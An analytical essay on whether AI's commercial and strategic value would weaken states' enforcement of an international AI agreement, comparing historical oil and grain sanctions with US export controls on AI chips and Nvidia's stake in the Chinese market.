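# Would AI's commercial and strategic value speed enforcement fatigue?

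## What enforcement fatigue is and what an AI agreement would have to enforce

Enforcement fatigue is the decline over time in the willingness of states to enforce a restriction that they adopted together. The enforcement coalition is the group of states whose joint action makes the restriction effective, and the target is the state or group of firms they mean to constrain. An older term, "sanctions fatigue", was in use by the end of the 1990s. *Learning from the Sanctions Decade* (Cortright and Lopez, 2000) applied it to members of the UN Security Council who had grown wary of embargoes, and attributed their wariness to the suffering of civilians in Iraq and Haiti. A coalition can therefore weaken for reasons other than lost trade.

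Some researchers want states to limit the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, much as they limit nuclear weapons. No such agreement is in force. If one were, its members would be tempted to relax enforcement, as members of other agreements are. AI's great commercial value would raise the reward for violating the agreement, but governments' fear of what a rival might do with AI would give them a reason to keep enforcing it.

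### How coalitions slacken

Fatigue takes three forms. A member can repeal the restriction openly. It can keep the restriction but exempt more and more goods or buyers from it. Or it can leave the text unchanged but stop inspecting, prosecuting violators and closing loopholes.

The American grain embargo against the Soviet Union is a case of quick, open repeal. Drezner (2000) recounts in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* that eight days after President Carter announced the embargo, Canada, the European Community, Australia and Argentina met and pledged not to exploit it. Within days the Soviet government offered Argentina 25 per cent above the market price. Argentina's agriculture minister said his country would not take part, and in April 1980 it signed a five-year export deal. Australia and then Canada also began selling more. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million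 tonnes of grain that year, and President Reagan lifted the embargo three months after taking office.

A government can stop enforcing a rule before repealing it. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. Four months later, amid protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule stayed on the books until November 2026, when the government formally rescinded most of it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Something similar is happening less openly with the sanctions on Russia. Chatham House notes that the United States has stalled in updating its enforcement against third parties since January 2025.

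Enforcement can be weak for reasons other than fatigue. When the League of Nations imposed sanctions on Italy in 1935, it left out oil, so the sanctions were weak from the first day. Fatigue came later, when member states gave up enforcing the rest, as the economist Iacoviello (2025) describes in *International Economic Sanctions*. Some governments lack the means to enforce sanctions. The UN put a trade embargo on Yugoslavia in May 1992 and conceded six months later that it was not working. Even after the UN had sent customs inspectors, more than a thousand loaded trucks a week were passing between Macedonia and Serbia, according to one report. Albania was hostile to the Serbs but could not stop the traffic over its own border. It is hard to tell from outside whether a government cannot police its border or no longer wants to. A government that is unable to enforce an embargo can also become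 unwilling to, because, as Drezner points out, smuggling on that scale creates pressure to make the trade legal.

Enforcement fatigue builds through defection, when a member, or a firm its government tolerates, does what the restriction forbids. Drezner separates covert "sanctions busting" by private firms from overt "backsliding" by governments. More monitoring can limit sanctions busting by raising the cost of illicit trade. Backsliding is harder to stop, because each member's resolve depends on what it expects the others to do, and one departure can lead to a series of others. The pressure on a government starts in the industries that trade with the target and grows over time, helped by the argument that the restriction has not changed the target's behaviour.

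Drezner concluded that ad hoc coalitions are "inherently fragile" and that backing from an international organisation makes them more stable, mainly by reassuring each member that the others are still cooperating. The organisation can also channel payments to wavering members, as happened with Jordan and Turkey during the sanctions on Iraq. The evidence on large coalitions is limited, because only 10 of the 110 cases in his comparison of cooperation and trade drew significant cooperation.

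### Bans on buying and bans on selling

Oil sanctions mostly forbid members to buy from the target, while chip controls forbid them to sell to it. Keeley (2000) observes in *The Sanctions on Iraq* that the export ban imposed on Iraq in 1990, which mainly affected oil, reduced the country's ability to pay for imports. Chip controls require a government licence to export advanced AI chips, or the machines that make them, to certain countries.

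The two kinds of ban put the cost on different people. Under a buying ban, refiners and motorists in the coalition pay somewhat more for oil from elsewhere, and a defector gets cheap oil. Under a selling ban, a few identifiable firms lose a customer, and a defector gets a sale, perhaps at a premium like the one Argentina took for its grain. A buying ban fails when the target finds other customers, while a selling ban fails when the target finds another supplier or learns to make the product itself. A lapse in a selling ban can also be hard to undo, because a chip that reaches the target during the lapse keeps working for years after the coalition tightens enforcement again.

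### AI chips and export licences

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple multiplications and additions at once, the operations that make up most of the work of training and running an AI model. Compute is the processing power this work uses, and engineers measure the total in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known AI chips, including the H100 and the later H200.

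Training frontier AI takes many chips. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the H100's peak, one chip would need some 32 years for a training run of 10²⁴ operations, and a thousand chips would need under two weeks. Real runs are slower because chips wait for data and for one another. Frontier runs are larger than that, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, puts the doubling time of their compute at about six months. He also writes that regulators target compute rather than data or algorithms because large training runs draw enough power for outsiders to detect, suppliers can withhold chips, and officials can quantify the operations performed.

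An American exporter who wants to send such chips to China applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department. Under BIS's *Review of license applications by BIS and other government agencies and departments*, officials consider the item, its end use and the reliability of each party, and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State may also review the application. Another BIS regulation, *Procedures for processing license applications*, sets the timetable. BIS has nine days to decide the application, return it or refer it to other departments. Those departments then have 30 days to make a recommendation, and one that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection. Disputes go through three committees and can end with the President. The whole process has a limit of 90 days, not counting time spent on such things as checks on the buyer or negotiations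 over conditions.

How strictly an export control limits sales depends largely on the licensing policy for the product and its destination. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless there is a strong reason to approve it, while under case-by-case review they judge each application on its merits. In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved H200-class chips bound for China from the first policy to the second. Exporters still need a licence. They must certify, among other things, that their shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what they ship to US customers, and that US orders will not be delayed. Yet BIS expected a hundred more applications a year, since companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. A government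 can therefore relax a sales ban considerably without repealing anything, which makes fatigue harder to spot in chip controls than in a grain embargo.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also tightened export controls that year. Companies in a restricted country can rent computing power from chips in another country instead of importing them, a practice called remote access. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a BIS rule in force since 19 November, requires a licence for chips that go to overseas data centres supplying significant compute to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold, converted from the export-law units Morrison Foerster gives, is about 570 of the fastest chips eligible for case-by-case review. The rule also extends licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS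 sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on.

### What the members of an AI agreement would police

Members of an international agreement to limit AI would have to monitor chip sales, the data centres that house the chips, and large training runs. One published draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². Any concentration of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility, and states outside the agreement would face export controls.

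Some parts of an AI agreement would be much easier to enforce than others. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that inspectors would do better to track chips from the factory than to hunt for secret data centres. The supply chain for chips is narrow, whereas advances in distributed training let many scattered sites work as one. Inspectors could start with existing tools, by counting the chips in a declared data centre and installing cameras to check that they stay there.

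Finding out what those chips are doing is the hard part. Inspectors might re-run some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. Or they might throttle the connections in and out of a group of chips, so that it can still answer users' questions but cannot usefully join a larger training run. Most such methods need years of research. Ansari also considers the devices a treaty would need most, such as tamper-proof meters on the chips, to be the least developed. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms and another four years to spread them widely enough. Current American controls cover chip sales and now some foreign data centres, but do not limit what American companies may train.

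### Weighing one member's incentives

A rule of thumb helps to keep the incentives apart. A member keeps enforcing while

B ≥ G + C

where B is the harm that its own enforcement averts, G is the gain it forgoes, and C is the cost of policing. G is the cost of restraint: the sales, revenue or capability that a member gives up by continuing to enforce. Iacoviello lists the costs to a state that imposes sanctions as forgone trade, enforcement expenses and possible retaliation. The first belongs in G and the second in C. Retaliation can go in G as well, since a member that quits may escape it.

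The words "its own" matter because the harm a member can avert by refusing to sell depends on whether others sell. Suppose a member forgoes a gain of 3 and spends 1 on policing, and its refusal averts harm worth 6, so it enforces. Then another supplier starts selling to the target. The target now has most of what it wanted, so the first member's refusal averts harm worth only 2, and that member stops enforcing too, although it fears the target as much as before. Something like this happened with the grain embargo. This is also why Drezner compares enforcement to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all members do better if everyone enforces, but each does better still by defecting while the others enforce.

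This is an aid to thought, not an established model. The three quantities have no common unit, and governments act on their guesses about them. A state also doesn't weigh them as a single actor. If the gains from selling are concentrated in a few firms or offices while the averted harm is diffuse, spread thinly over a whole population, G may count for more in politics than its size warrants. The humanitarian fatigue of the 1990s fits only loosely, as something that members subtracted from B.

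With those reservations, the first hypothesis is that AI raises G, because chips and the models trained on them are worth so much, and members defect sooner than they would from an oil embargo. The second is that AI raises B, because a rival with advanced AI looks so dangerous, and members hold on longer. Both effects could well be present at once, since a more capable system is more profitable to sell and more alarming in the wrong hands. The outcome then depends on whether G or B grows faster for each member.

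### What would count as evidence

The first hypothesis would be supported if governments loosened restrictions under pressure from firms with sales at stake, while their estimate of the danger remained unchanged. The second would be supported if governments turned down profitable sales, or tightened their rules, as the danger seemed to grow. Licences, penalties and inspectors' budgets are better evidence than stated reasons. In its January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security justified easier sales to China by citing the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. Readers can't tell from the rule's text whether the government believes this and has revised its estimate of B, or just finds it convenient and has given way to G.

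Chip controls, in place since October 2022, are the closest thing to a test of either hypothesis, but only a partial one. They are imposed by a coalition, led by one state, to withhold technology from a rival outside it. In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warns that countries which tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or new licence requirements. An ally may therefore be complying to avoid American penalties, so its compliance is weak evidence of how it judges the danger. Unlike typical sanctions, the controls also do not offer the target relief for changing course. Iacoviello sees little expectation that the restrictions on chip-making technology will be lifted, whatever China does.

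If an agreement included the rival, competitors would limit themselves and jointly enforce limits on everyone, which would change both sides of the inequality. Under today's controls, the United States gives up chip sales but keeps building its own AI. Under a draft like that of Scher and colleagues, it would also give up building more capable models, which would make G far larger. B would be larger too, because China would accept the same limit in return, and American enforcement would protect a bargain that also held back Chinese AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist, so any estimate of how long such a bargain would last has to rest on restrictions that states have already tried to enforce.

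## Who gains when oil sanctions are broken

The UN embargo on Iraq left an unusually full record of who made money by breaking it. The embargo began in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and lasted until 2003. From December 1996, a large exception called the Oil-for-Food Programme let Iraq sell oil to buyers it chose. The buyers paid into a UN-controlled account, and most of the money went on food, medicine and other civilian goods from suppliers that Iraq also chose. After Saddam Hussein's government fell, the UN Secretary-General appointed Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, to lead an inquiry into abuses of the programme.

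### Where Iraq's illicit income came from

In a 2005 statement, *Iraq Oil-for-Food Programme*, Volcker's Independent Inquiry Committee estimated that Iraq earned $10.99 billion from oil smuggled outside the programme and about $1.8 billion from manipulating the programme itself. Some $9.96 billion of the smuggling income came from "trade protocols" that Iraq negotiated with the governments of Jordan, Syria, Turkey and Egypt, so "smuggled" is a loose word for most of this trade. *Iraq* (Blanchard and Katzman, 2007), a report for the US Congress, reproduces the committee's breakdown and describes the other party to each trade.

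| Source of income | Iraq's income, 1990–2003 | Who else gained |
|---|---|---|
| Oil sold to Jordan | $5,976 million | Jordan, which got cheap oil and paid partly in goods and debt relief |
| Oil sold to Syria | $3,132 million | Syria, which paid about half the world price |
| Oil sold to Turkey | $807 million | Truck operators, and the Turkish government through taxes |
| Oil sold to Egypt | $45 million | Egyptian buyers |
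| Private oil sales | $1,030 million | Smugglers and middlemen |
| Kickbacks on imports | $1,583 million | Suppliers, who kept a small fee |
| Surcharges on legal oil sales | $229 million | Oil traders and holders of allocations |

Syria perhaps got the best bargain. It refined the Iraqi crude for use at home, which let it export its own oil at the full world price. A buyer who pays half price saves as much as it spends, so Syria's gain was probably close to the $3.1 billion that Iraq earned. Iraq kept only about half of the proceeds from oil smuggled through the Persian Gulf. Middlemen took a quarter, and Iran's Revolutionary Guard took another quarter for letting ships hug the Iranian coast. Iraq later diverted oil from the Gulf to the Syrian pipeline, where it had fewer middlemen to pay.

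The abuse inside the programme depended on Iraq selling oil below the market price. Each month Iraq proposed a price for UN overseers to review, and if it was below the market, anyone with the right to buy could resell at a profit. Iraq gave these rights, as vouchers, to companies, politicians and political parties it wanted to influence. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *IRAQ*, a CIA-led investigation put a holder's extra profit at 10 to 35 cents a barrel and found that 30 per cent of the vouchers went to recipients in Russia, 15 per cent to those in France and 10 per cent to those in China. All three countries had permanent seats on the Security Council and wanted looser sanctions. This doesn't show that the vouchers changed their votes, because their energy companies had also signed exploration deals that depended on the sanctions ending.

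Iraq then claimed part of the traders' profit. Former Iraqi officials told US Senate investigators that Saddam Hussein ordered a surcharge after hearing how much foreign traders were making from Iraqi oil. From September 2000, buyers had to secretly pay his government 10 to 30 cents a barrel. Suppliers of Iraq's imports charged the UN account for first-rate goods, delivered worse ones and passed most of the difference to Baghdad. This hurt ordinary Iraqis, who got poor and sometimes useless goods.

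Many firms went along with this. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Volcker's committee accused nearly half of some 4,500 participating companies. Blanchard and Katzman cite higher proportions from the same inquiry: 139 of the 248 companies that bought oil paid surcharges, and 2,253 of the 3,614 that supplied the part of Iraq under Baghdad's control paid kickbacks or knowingly delivered inferior goods. The 139 and 2,253 add up to about 2,400 firms, which is 62 per cent of the companies in the two counts and 53 per cent of 4,500. The accounts differ mostly in which companies they include in the total.

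### Sales that the enforcers tolerated

Iraq made its largest sanctions-breaking oil sales openly, to its neighbours. In the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Report on Illegal Surcharges on Oil-for-Food Contracts* (2005), the subcommittee's minority staff concluded that the United States and other UN members knew of these sales and did little to stop them. The staff valued the sales at over $8 billion, somewhat below Volcker's figure for the same four countries. From 1994 Congress voted every year to cut aid to countries that broke the embargo, but the Clinton and Bush administrations waived the penalty every year for Jordan and Turkey.

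American officials had reason to tolerate Jordan's purchases of discounted Iraqi oil. They believed that Jordan's economy depended on the oil, and they wanted Jordan to keep supporting the other sanctions and the Middle East peace process. The discount therefore worked like the payments that, in Drezner's account, keep wavering members in a coalition, except that it came from Iraq, the target of the sanctions. Jordan's purchases are weak evidence of enforcement fatigue, because Jordan told the Security Council about them soon after the 1991 Gulf War and they were closer to an exemption from the start. Syria's imports are better evidence, since the pipeline from Iraq reopened only in late 2000, a decade into the embargo.

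By then the states that gained from the trade could also block attempts to police it. Syria joined the Security Council in 2002, and because the Council's sanctions committee worked by consensus, Syria could stop any inquiry into its own imports. France and Russia also opposed tough action against Syria. That year the Council dropped an American plan for stricter border controls, largely because Iraq's neighbours objected that the controls would harm their economies.

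The Senate staff's most striking case dates from February and March 2003, just before the American invasion. Seven tankers loaded more than 7 million barrels of oil at the Iraqi port of Khor al-Amaya and sailed through the Persian Gulf with the full knowledge of a naval force under a US commander. Jordan paid Iraq just over $53 million for the oil, less than $8 a barrel, and sold it at a large profit. The stated purpose was to secure Jordan's supply in case of war.

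Concern for Iraqi civilians also weakened enforcement, and we cannot separate its effect from that of cheap oil using the available record. A government that sympathised with ordinary Iraqis and also bought their oil at a discount had little reason to work out which motive was stronger.

### The discount on Russian oil

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States, the European Union and Britain restricted trade in Russian oil, while China, India and others went on buying it. These buyers risk US penalties, and their cargoes may have to wait at sea or turn back, so Russia has to compensate them with a lower price. This discount is their reward for ignoring the sanctions, and it lasts only while other buyers stay away. If everyone bought Russian oil freely, they would compete for it until the discount was gone.

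A refinery that processes 200,000 barrels a day and pays $5 a barrel below the market price saves $1 million a day. It can sell its diesel at the usual price and keep the saving, unless competition or a price rule makes it pass some on. Shippers and traders also take a share. In late November 2025, Russia's main export crude sold for about $41 to $44 a barrel at the country's western ports and for $58.66 delivered to India, according to Datamar News' *More Russian Tankers Forced to Wait or Reroute After Washington Tightens Sanctions*. Some of the $15 to $17 difference is the ordinary cost of a long voyage. The rest can go to shipowners, insurers and traders willing to handle such cargoes.

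In October 2025, the United States imposed sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies, and many buyers decided that the reward of buying Russian oil no longer outweighed the risk. The Moscow Times' *Tanker Carrying Russian Oil to India U-Turns* (2025) describes a ship with about 730,000 barrels of Rosneft crude that reversed course between Denmark and Germany. Indian refiners paused their Russian imports, and Reliance, the country's largest buyer of Russian oil, said it would comply with the sanctions.

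### How a price shock reopened the trade in 2026

Five months later, the same US administration began to ease its sanctions on Russian oil. The United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran had almost completely closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil and gas normally passes. Crude rose above $100 a barrel, as Oil & Gas Journal's *US eases oil sanctions on Russia to curb spiking fuel prices* (2026) reported. In response, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers American sanctions, issued general licences, which let anyone carry out a type of transaction that sanctions would otherwise forbid, without applying for permission.

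| Issued in 2026 | Licence | What it allowed | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March | 133 | Sale to India of Russian oil already at sea | 4 April |
| 12 March | 134 | Sale to other buyers too, if loaded by 12 March | 11 April |
| 19 March | 134A | The same cargoes, on amended terms | 11 April |
| 17 April | 134B | Cargoes loaded by 17 April | 16 May |
| 18 May | 134C | The same terms as 134B, for longer | 17 June |
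| 9 October | 135 | Russian diesel, including imports into the United States | 7 April 2027 |

India was the first to benefit. In February, according to Baker McKenzie's *Temporary OFAC General Licenses Authorize Transactions Involving Russian-Origin Crude Oil*, the administration removed tariffs it had imposed on Indian goods because India bought Russian oil. In March it issued a licence authorising those purchases. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the licence a "deliberately short-term measure", as Quinn Emanuel's *OFAC Issues Temporary Authorization for Delivery of Russian Oil to India* notes. A week later OFAC's *Issuance of Russia-related General License* (2026) announced a second licence, which was not limited to India.

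That licence expired on 11 April. Bessent said he would not renew it, then renewed it two days later. He told a Senate panel that more than ten of the poorest and most energy-vulnerable countries had asked him for an extension (Dlouhy, 2026, *U.S. allows Russia oil sales waiver to expire despite tight market*). India and Indonesia had also lobbied. The waiver lapsed again on 16 May, and the Treasury issued another on 18 May, though some accounts treat the lapse as the end of the waiver. Bloomberg's *US Issues New Russia Oil Waiver as Iran War Crunches Supplies* (2026) reported that the Treasury issued it under pressure to rein in fuel costs. The new waiver expires on 17 June (Baker McKenzie, *OFAC Issues General License No. 134C*).

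This time the government let the waiver on Russian oil sanctions expire. The day before it expired, President Trump said that he could soon restore the sanctions "because the oil is now flowing" through Hormuz, according to The Moscow Times' *White House Allows Russian Oil Sanctions Waiver to Expire for Third Time* (2026). But on 22 June the Treasury eased sanctions on Iran by temporarily authorising the production, sale and shipment of Iranian oil, according to Schuler's *Trump Treasury Issues Sweeping Iran Oil Waiver* (2026).

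The next relaxation on Russia concerned diesel. American diesel reached a record $6.53 a gallon on 22 September. It still cost $6.28 on 9 October, up from $3.68 a year earlier, as Ben Xie reported for China's state news agency in *U.S. sanctions relief on Russian diesel unlikely to cool fuel prices* (2026). That day, Trump announced that he had agreed with President Putin on new supplies of Russian diesel. He had signed a law to restrict Russia's energy revenue the month before, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Trump Announces Russian Diesel Deal as US Eases Fuel Sanctions* (2026). Congressional elections were less than four weeks away, and *Dissecting Trump's Deal for Russian Diesel* (Anderson, 2026) calls the announcement a transparent attempt to address voters' concern about fuel prices.

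The spring waivers had covered only oil already on ships. OFAC's *General License No. 135* (2026) was a larger concession. It set no loading date, lasted six months and let Americans import the fuel themselves, but consumers stood to gain little. Russia had offered about 36 million barrels in all, and the world was short of some 1.6 million barrels of diesel a day, so the offer would have covered the shortfall for about three weeks. One analyst Xie quotes expected at best a tiny dip in prices around New York and New Jersey.

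The Treasury's permission was not enough to restart trade. Senators from both parties urged Trump to reverse the decision. State and federal officials warned that handling the Russian diesel could still have legal consequences, and by early November two tankers bound for the United States had changed course, according to PBS News' *Tankers carrying Russian diesel change course, raising doubts about shipments to U.S* (2026).

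Britain and the European Union did not follow the United States. Their import bans and price cap on Russian fuel remained fully in force in October, according to Ship & Bunker's *US Lifts Sanctions on Russian Diesel for Six Months After Trump-Putin Call*. Unlike the coalition behind the grain embargo, this one did not unravel, even though its most powerful member repeatedly relaxed its rules and its other main members faced the same world oil market. European governments regard the sanctions as essential to depriving Russia of money for the war in Ukraine, so they probably give more weight than the United States does to the harm that enforcement prevents.

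The administration's record is good evidence that the price mattered. It sanctioned Rosneft and Lukoil when diesel cost about $3.70 a gallon, relaxed its rules when fuel became scarce, and let the crude waiver end once oil was moving through Hormuz again. This pattern counts against the argument that it was already inclined to go easy on Russia and used the Iran war as an excuse. A price shock can evidently weaken enforcement within days, much faster than the gradual slackening in Iraq. The economic cost of keeping sanctions in place jumps for a few months and then falls back.

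It is less clear who gained from the waivers. In March, the Washington think tank FDD argued in *Russia Sanctions Relief Offers Moscow a Windfall, Little Relief to Energy Markets* (2026) that most of the benefit went to Russia. Bessent replied to such criticism in testimony in June, saying that Russia had earned very little extra because its oil "was always going to China" and could now go to American allies instead (Space War, *Treasury chief says US may issue country-specific sanction waivers for oil*). His argument is about volume, but even if Russia sold no more oil, it could bargain with more buyers, which would tend to shrink the discount and raise its income per barrel. China would then lose part of its reward to Russia and the newly permitted buyers.

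### Are the gains from oil really diffuse?

Oil suits sanctions-breakers because one barrel is much like another. Iraq generally refused to sign contracts with American companies in the later years of Oil-for-Food, but the United States still became the largest consumer of the programme's oil, taking about half of it, because traders bought it from other companies and shipped it there. Oil also has many buyers, so a seller can replace those who drop out. When Iraq began to demand surcharges, many companies cut their purchases sharply. Bayoil, a trading company in Houston, bought more, and at one point bought about a fifth of all the oil in the programme.

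Bayoil's case suggests that the gains from breaking an oil embargo are less diffuse than people usually assume. Bayoil brought more than 200 million barrels into the United States during the surcharge period, and a margin of 30 cents a barrel on that volume comes to more than $60 million. If the same 30 cents reached millions of motorists as cheaper fuel, it would save them about 0.7 cents a gallon, at 42 gallons to the barrel, which no driver would notice.

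In 2001 American and British officials tried to end the surcharges by having the UN set the price of Iraqi oil after each sale, which left traders little profit to share with Baghdad. Bayoil had reason to protect its margins, and the Senate staff found that it lobbied intensively against American efforts to use pricing in this way. The new method worked, and the surcharges ended in September 2002, but it also reduced Iraq's oil sales by about a quarter before they recovered. Meanwhile OFAC gave violations of the programme a low priority and barely looked at Bayoil. The US government indicted the company only in 2005, two years after the programme had ended.

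Nearly all the documented gains from Iraqi oil went to a small number of recipients, including governments, traders, truck operators and voucher holders. Jordan is the main exception, since its whole economy relied on the cheap oil. Refiners and shippers are the first to receive the discount on Russian oil. Consumers benefit from any part of the discount these firms pass on, and from any fall in world prices when more oil reaches the market.

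Diffuse interests nevertheless did more than concentrated ones to bring about the waivers of 2026. The documented pressure came from voters facing record diesel prices and from governments of countries that import most of their fuel. Refiners may have lobbied those governments in private, and India's government owns some of its refiners. But a sudden rise in fuel prices affects almost everyone at once and gives people a reason to demand the same thing from their government just before an election. A firm that wants to sell AI chips to a forbidden customer has no such broad public pressure on its side, and the sales it forgoes may grow steadily instead of rising and falling with a price.

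The two kinds of gain also seem to differ in how long they last. A public emergency led to the crude waiver of 2026, which ended within four months. Jordan's purchases of Iraqi oil, backed by a government, a yearly contract and an American exemption, continued until the 2003 invasion.

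## Who gains when AI chip controls are relaxed

When a government relaxes its chip controls, Nvidia stands to make most of the immediate profit. Its smaller American competitor AMD also gains, as do the Chinese companies that buy the chips and, since 2025, the US Treasury. Only a handful of organisations gain, whereas hundreds of millions of motorists wanted cheaper fuel in 2026. The economist Mancur Olson gave the best-known explanation of why the number of winners matters in politics.

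### Why small groups organise more easily

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Olson asked why some groups campaign for their shared interests while others, with just as much at stake, do nothing. He argued that each member would rather leave the work to others, because a new policy benefits everyone in the group, including those who did nothing to bring it about. This temptation is weaker in a small group, where each member gets a large share of the benefit and the others notice when someone stops contributing.

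If relaxing a rule were worth $10 billion and 100 million households shared the gain equally, each would get $100. A household that gave $20 to a campaign for the change would barely improve the campaign's chances, and it would get its $100 anyway if the campaign succeeded without its help. A dollar from every household would pay for a $100 million campaign, but nobody can make them all contribute.

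Now suppose one firm gets the whole $10 billion. Spending $50 million on lawyers, economists and lobbyists is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than half a percentage point. The firm can also keep those people on staff for the next review of the rule. It may have millions of shareholders, but they don't have to organise, because the executives act for them.

Olson also expected the largest member of a small group to do more than its share of the work, while smaller members benefit without contributing. If he was right, we would expect Nvidia to make most of the effort to loosen chip controls and AMD to profit from many of the same changes.

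His theory explains organised pressure better than it explains elections, which gave motorists influence in 2026 without their having to organise. A chipmaker that wants looser controls has to make the case itself.

### What the Chinese market is worth to Nvidia

In April 2025 the US government restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier controls. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, the last before the restriction, Nvidia's revenue from China was $17.11 billion, about 13 per cent of its total, according to Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region*. If Chinese sales earned a gross margin of 75 per cent, Nvidia's recent average, they brought in nearly $13 billion before research, overheads and tax. Nvidia's stake in the Chinese market is therefore similar in size to the $10 billion in the example.

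The $17.11 billion figure is based on customers' billing addresses. Nvidia now sorts revenue by the location of customers' headquarters, which raises the figure for the same year to $25.0 billion. The annual figures below come from edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, which reproduces company accounts, and the half-year figures come from a quarterly filing by Nvidia (2026).

| Period | Revenue from customers based in China | Total revenue | China's share |
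|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| Year to January 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
| Year to January 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |
| Half-year to July 2026 | $12.4 billion | $177.8 billion | 7% |

China's share of sales has fallen by almost two-thirds since the year before the ban, mainly because sales elsewhere have grown so fast. In dollars, sales to China in the first half of the current financial year were running at the same rate as in the year to January 2025.

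Few of these sales are AI chips shipped to China. In the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia sent China $4.6 billion of data-centre products from its Hopper family, which includes the H20 and H200. In the same quarter a year later it sent none, according to Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026). In the next quarter, such shipments made up less than 1 per cent of data-centre revenue, or under $890 million, while customers based in China spent $7.9 billion in all.

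Some of the difference must come from PCs, workstations and other products outside the data centre, but not all of it, because Nvidia's worldwide revenue from those products was only $7.2 billion that quarter. Nvidia also cautions that its direct customers may be based in one country while the chips go to another. A Chinese manufacturer building servers for a foreign cloud company would count as a Chinese customer, as would a Chinese company buying equipment for a data centre in Malaysia. Total revenue from Chinese customers is therefore a poor guide to what the controls cost Nvidia, and the Hopper shipments are a better one.

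The ban also left Nvidia with chips it could not easily sell. It took a $4.5 billion charge, about a tenth of its revenue that quarter, for surplus H20s and supplies it had agreed to buy. The H20 was a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, and few buyers elsewhere wanted it. By the end of July 2025, Nvidia had sold about $650 million of H20s outside China, which let it reverse $180 million of the charge (Nvidia, 2025).

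Nvidia has so far gained little from being allowed to sell AI chips to China. After the US government allowed the H20 back into China, sales came to only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call, which attributes the missing orders to geopolitics and growing competition in China. From February 2026 the US government also licensed small shipments of the more powerful H200. The Chinese government restricted these sales, so Nvidia could not sell all the chips it had licences for and took another charge, of $0.4 billion. Its forecast of $130 billion in revenue for the quarter to January 2027 assumes no sales of data-centre computing products to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

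Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the potential much higher in November 2025, when he estimated the Chinese market for data-centre computing at about $50 billion a year. He had an interest in giving a high figure, and Nvidia would have to share the market with AMD and Chinese chipmakers. The full $50 billion would be about 11 per cent of what Nvidia would earn in a year at its October 2026 pace. Nvidia therefore stands to earn very little from China under the present licences, but could earn tens of billions of dollars a year if both governments allowed its best products in.

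### AMD and the US Treasury

AMD has a similar stake to Nvidia's for its size, but far less money to gain. Its counterpart to Nvidia's H20 is the MI308. The 2025 restrictions cost AMD about $800 million in charges for inventory and related items, or about 3 per cent of its $25.8 billion revenue the year before. Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge was a similar proportion of its revenue. In the last quarter of 2025, after the government had licensed some sales, AMD reported about $390 million in revenue from MI308s sold to China, a little under 4 per cent of its total revenue.

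The US government gained its own financial interest in chip sales to China in August 2025, when President Trump offered to allow them in exchange for 15 per cent of the revenue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent soon presented the arrangement as a model for other companies selling sensitive technology. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors the government expected its 15 per cent but had published no regulation requiring it. The government's share of the following quarter's $50 million in H20 sales would have been $7.5 million.

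For the H200, the government instead uses a 25 per cent tariff, which Nvidia pays when the chips enter the United States for the inspection their licences require. If the tariff applied to the full sale price, it would have raised at most about $220 million in the quarter to July 2026. Nvidia's income tax expense for the same quarter was $11.8 billion, so the Treasury has much more to gain from Nvidia's overall success than from its sales to China.

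That could change if the trade grew. A 25 per cent levy on Huang's $50 billion market would bring in $12.5 billion a year, which the US government would lose if it refused licences. Turkey similarly taxed truck operators who carried forbidden oil during the embargo on Iraq, although it only tolerated that trade, whereas the US government has licensed the sales it taxes.

The tariff also reduces what Nvidia gains from relaxation, because the company has been unable to pass any of it on to customers and does not expect to. At its usual margin, Nvidia keeps $75 of every $100 in sales after paying to make the chips. A tariff on the full price would reduce that to $50, so Nvidia would earn 50% more by selling to a buyer elsewhere at the same price.

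### The mark-up on smuggled chips

Chinese companies pay extra for smuggled AI chips, whereas buyers of Russian oil get a discount for defying sanctions. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese distributors were selling a unit of eight B200s, among Nvidia's most advanced chips at the time, for about $489,000. That was about 50 per cent more than the average American price for similar equipment, which implies an American price of about $326,000 and a mark-up of about $163,000. The people who obtain the chips, disguise their destination, move them and resell them share the mark-up, which has to cover their costs and compensate them for the risk of prison.

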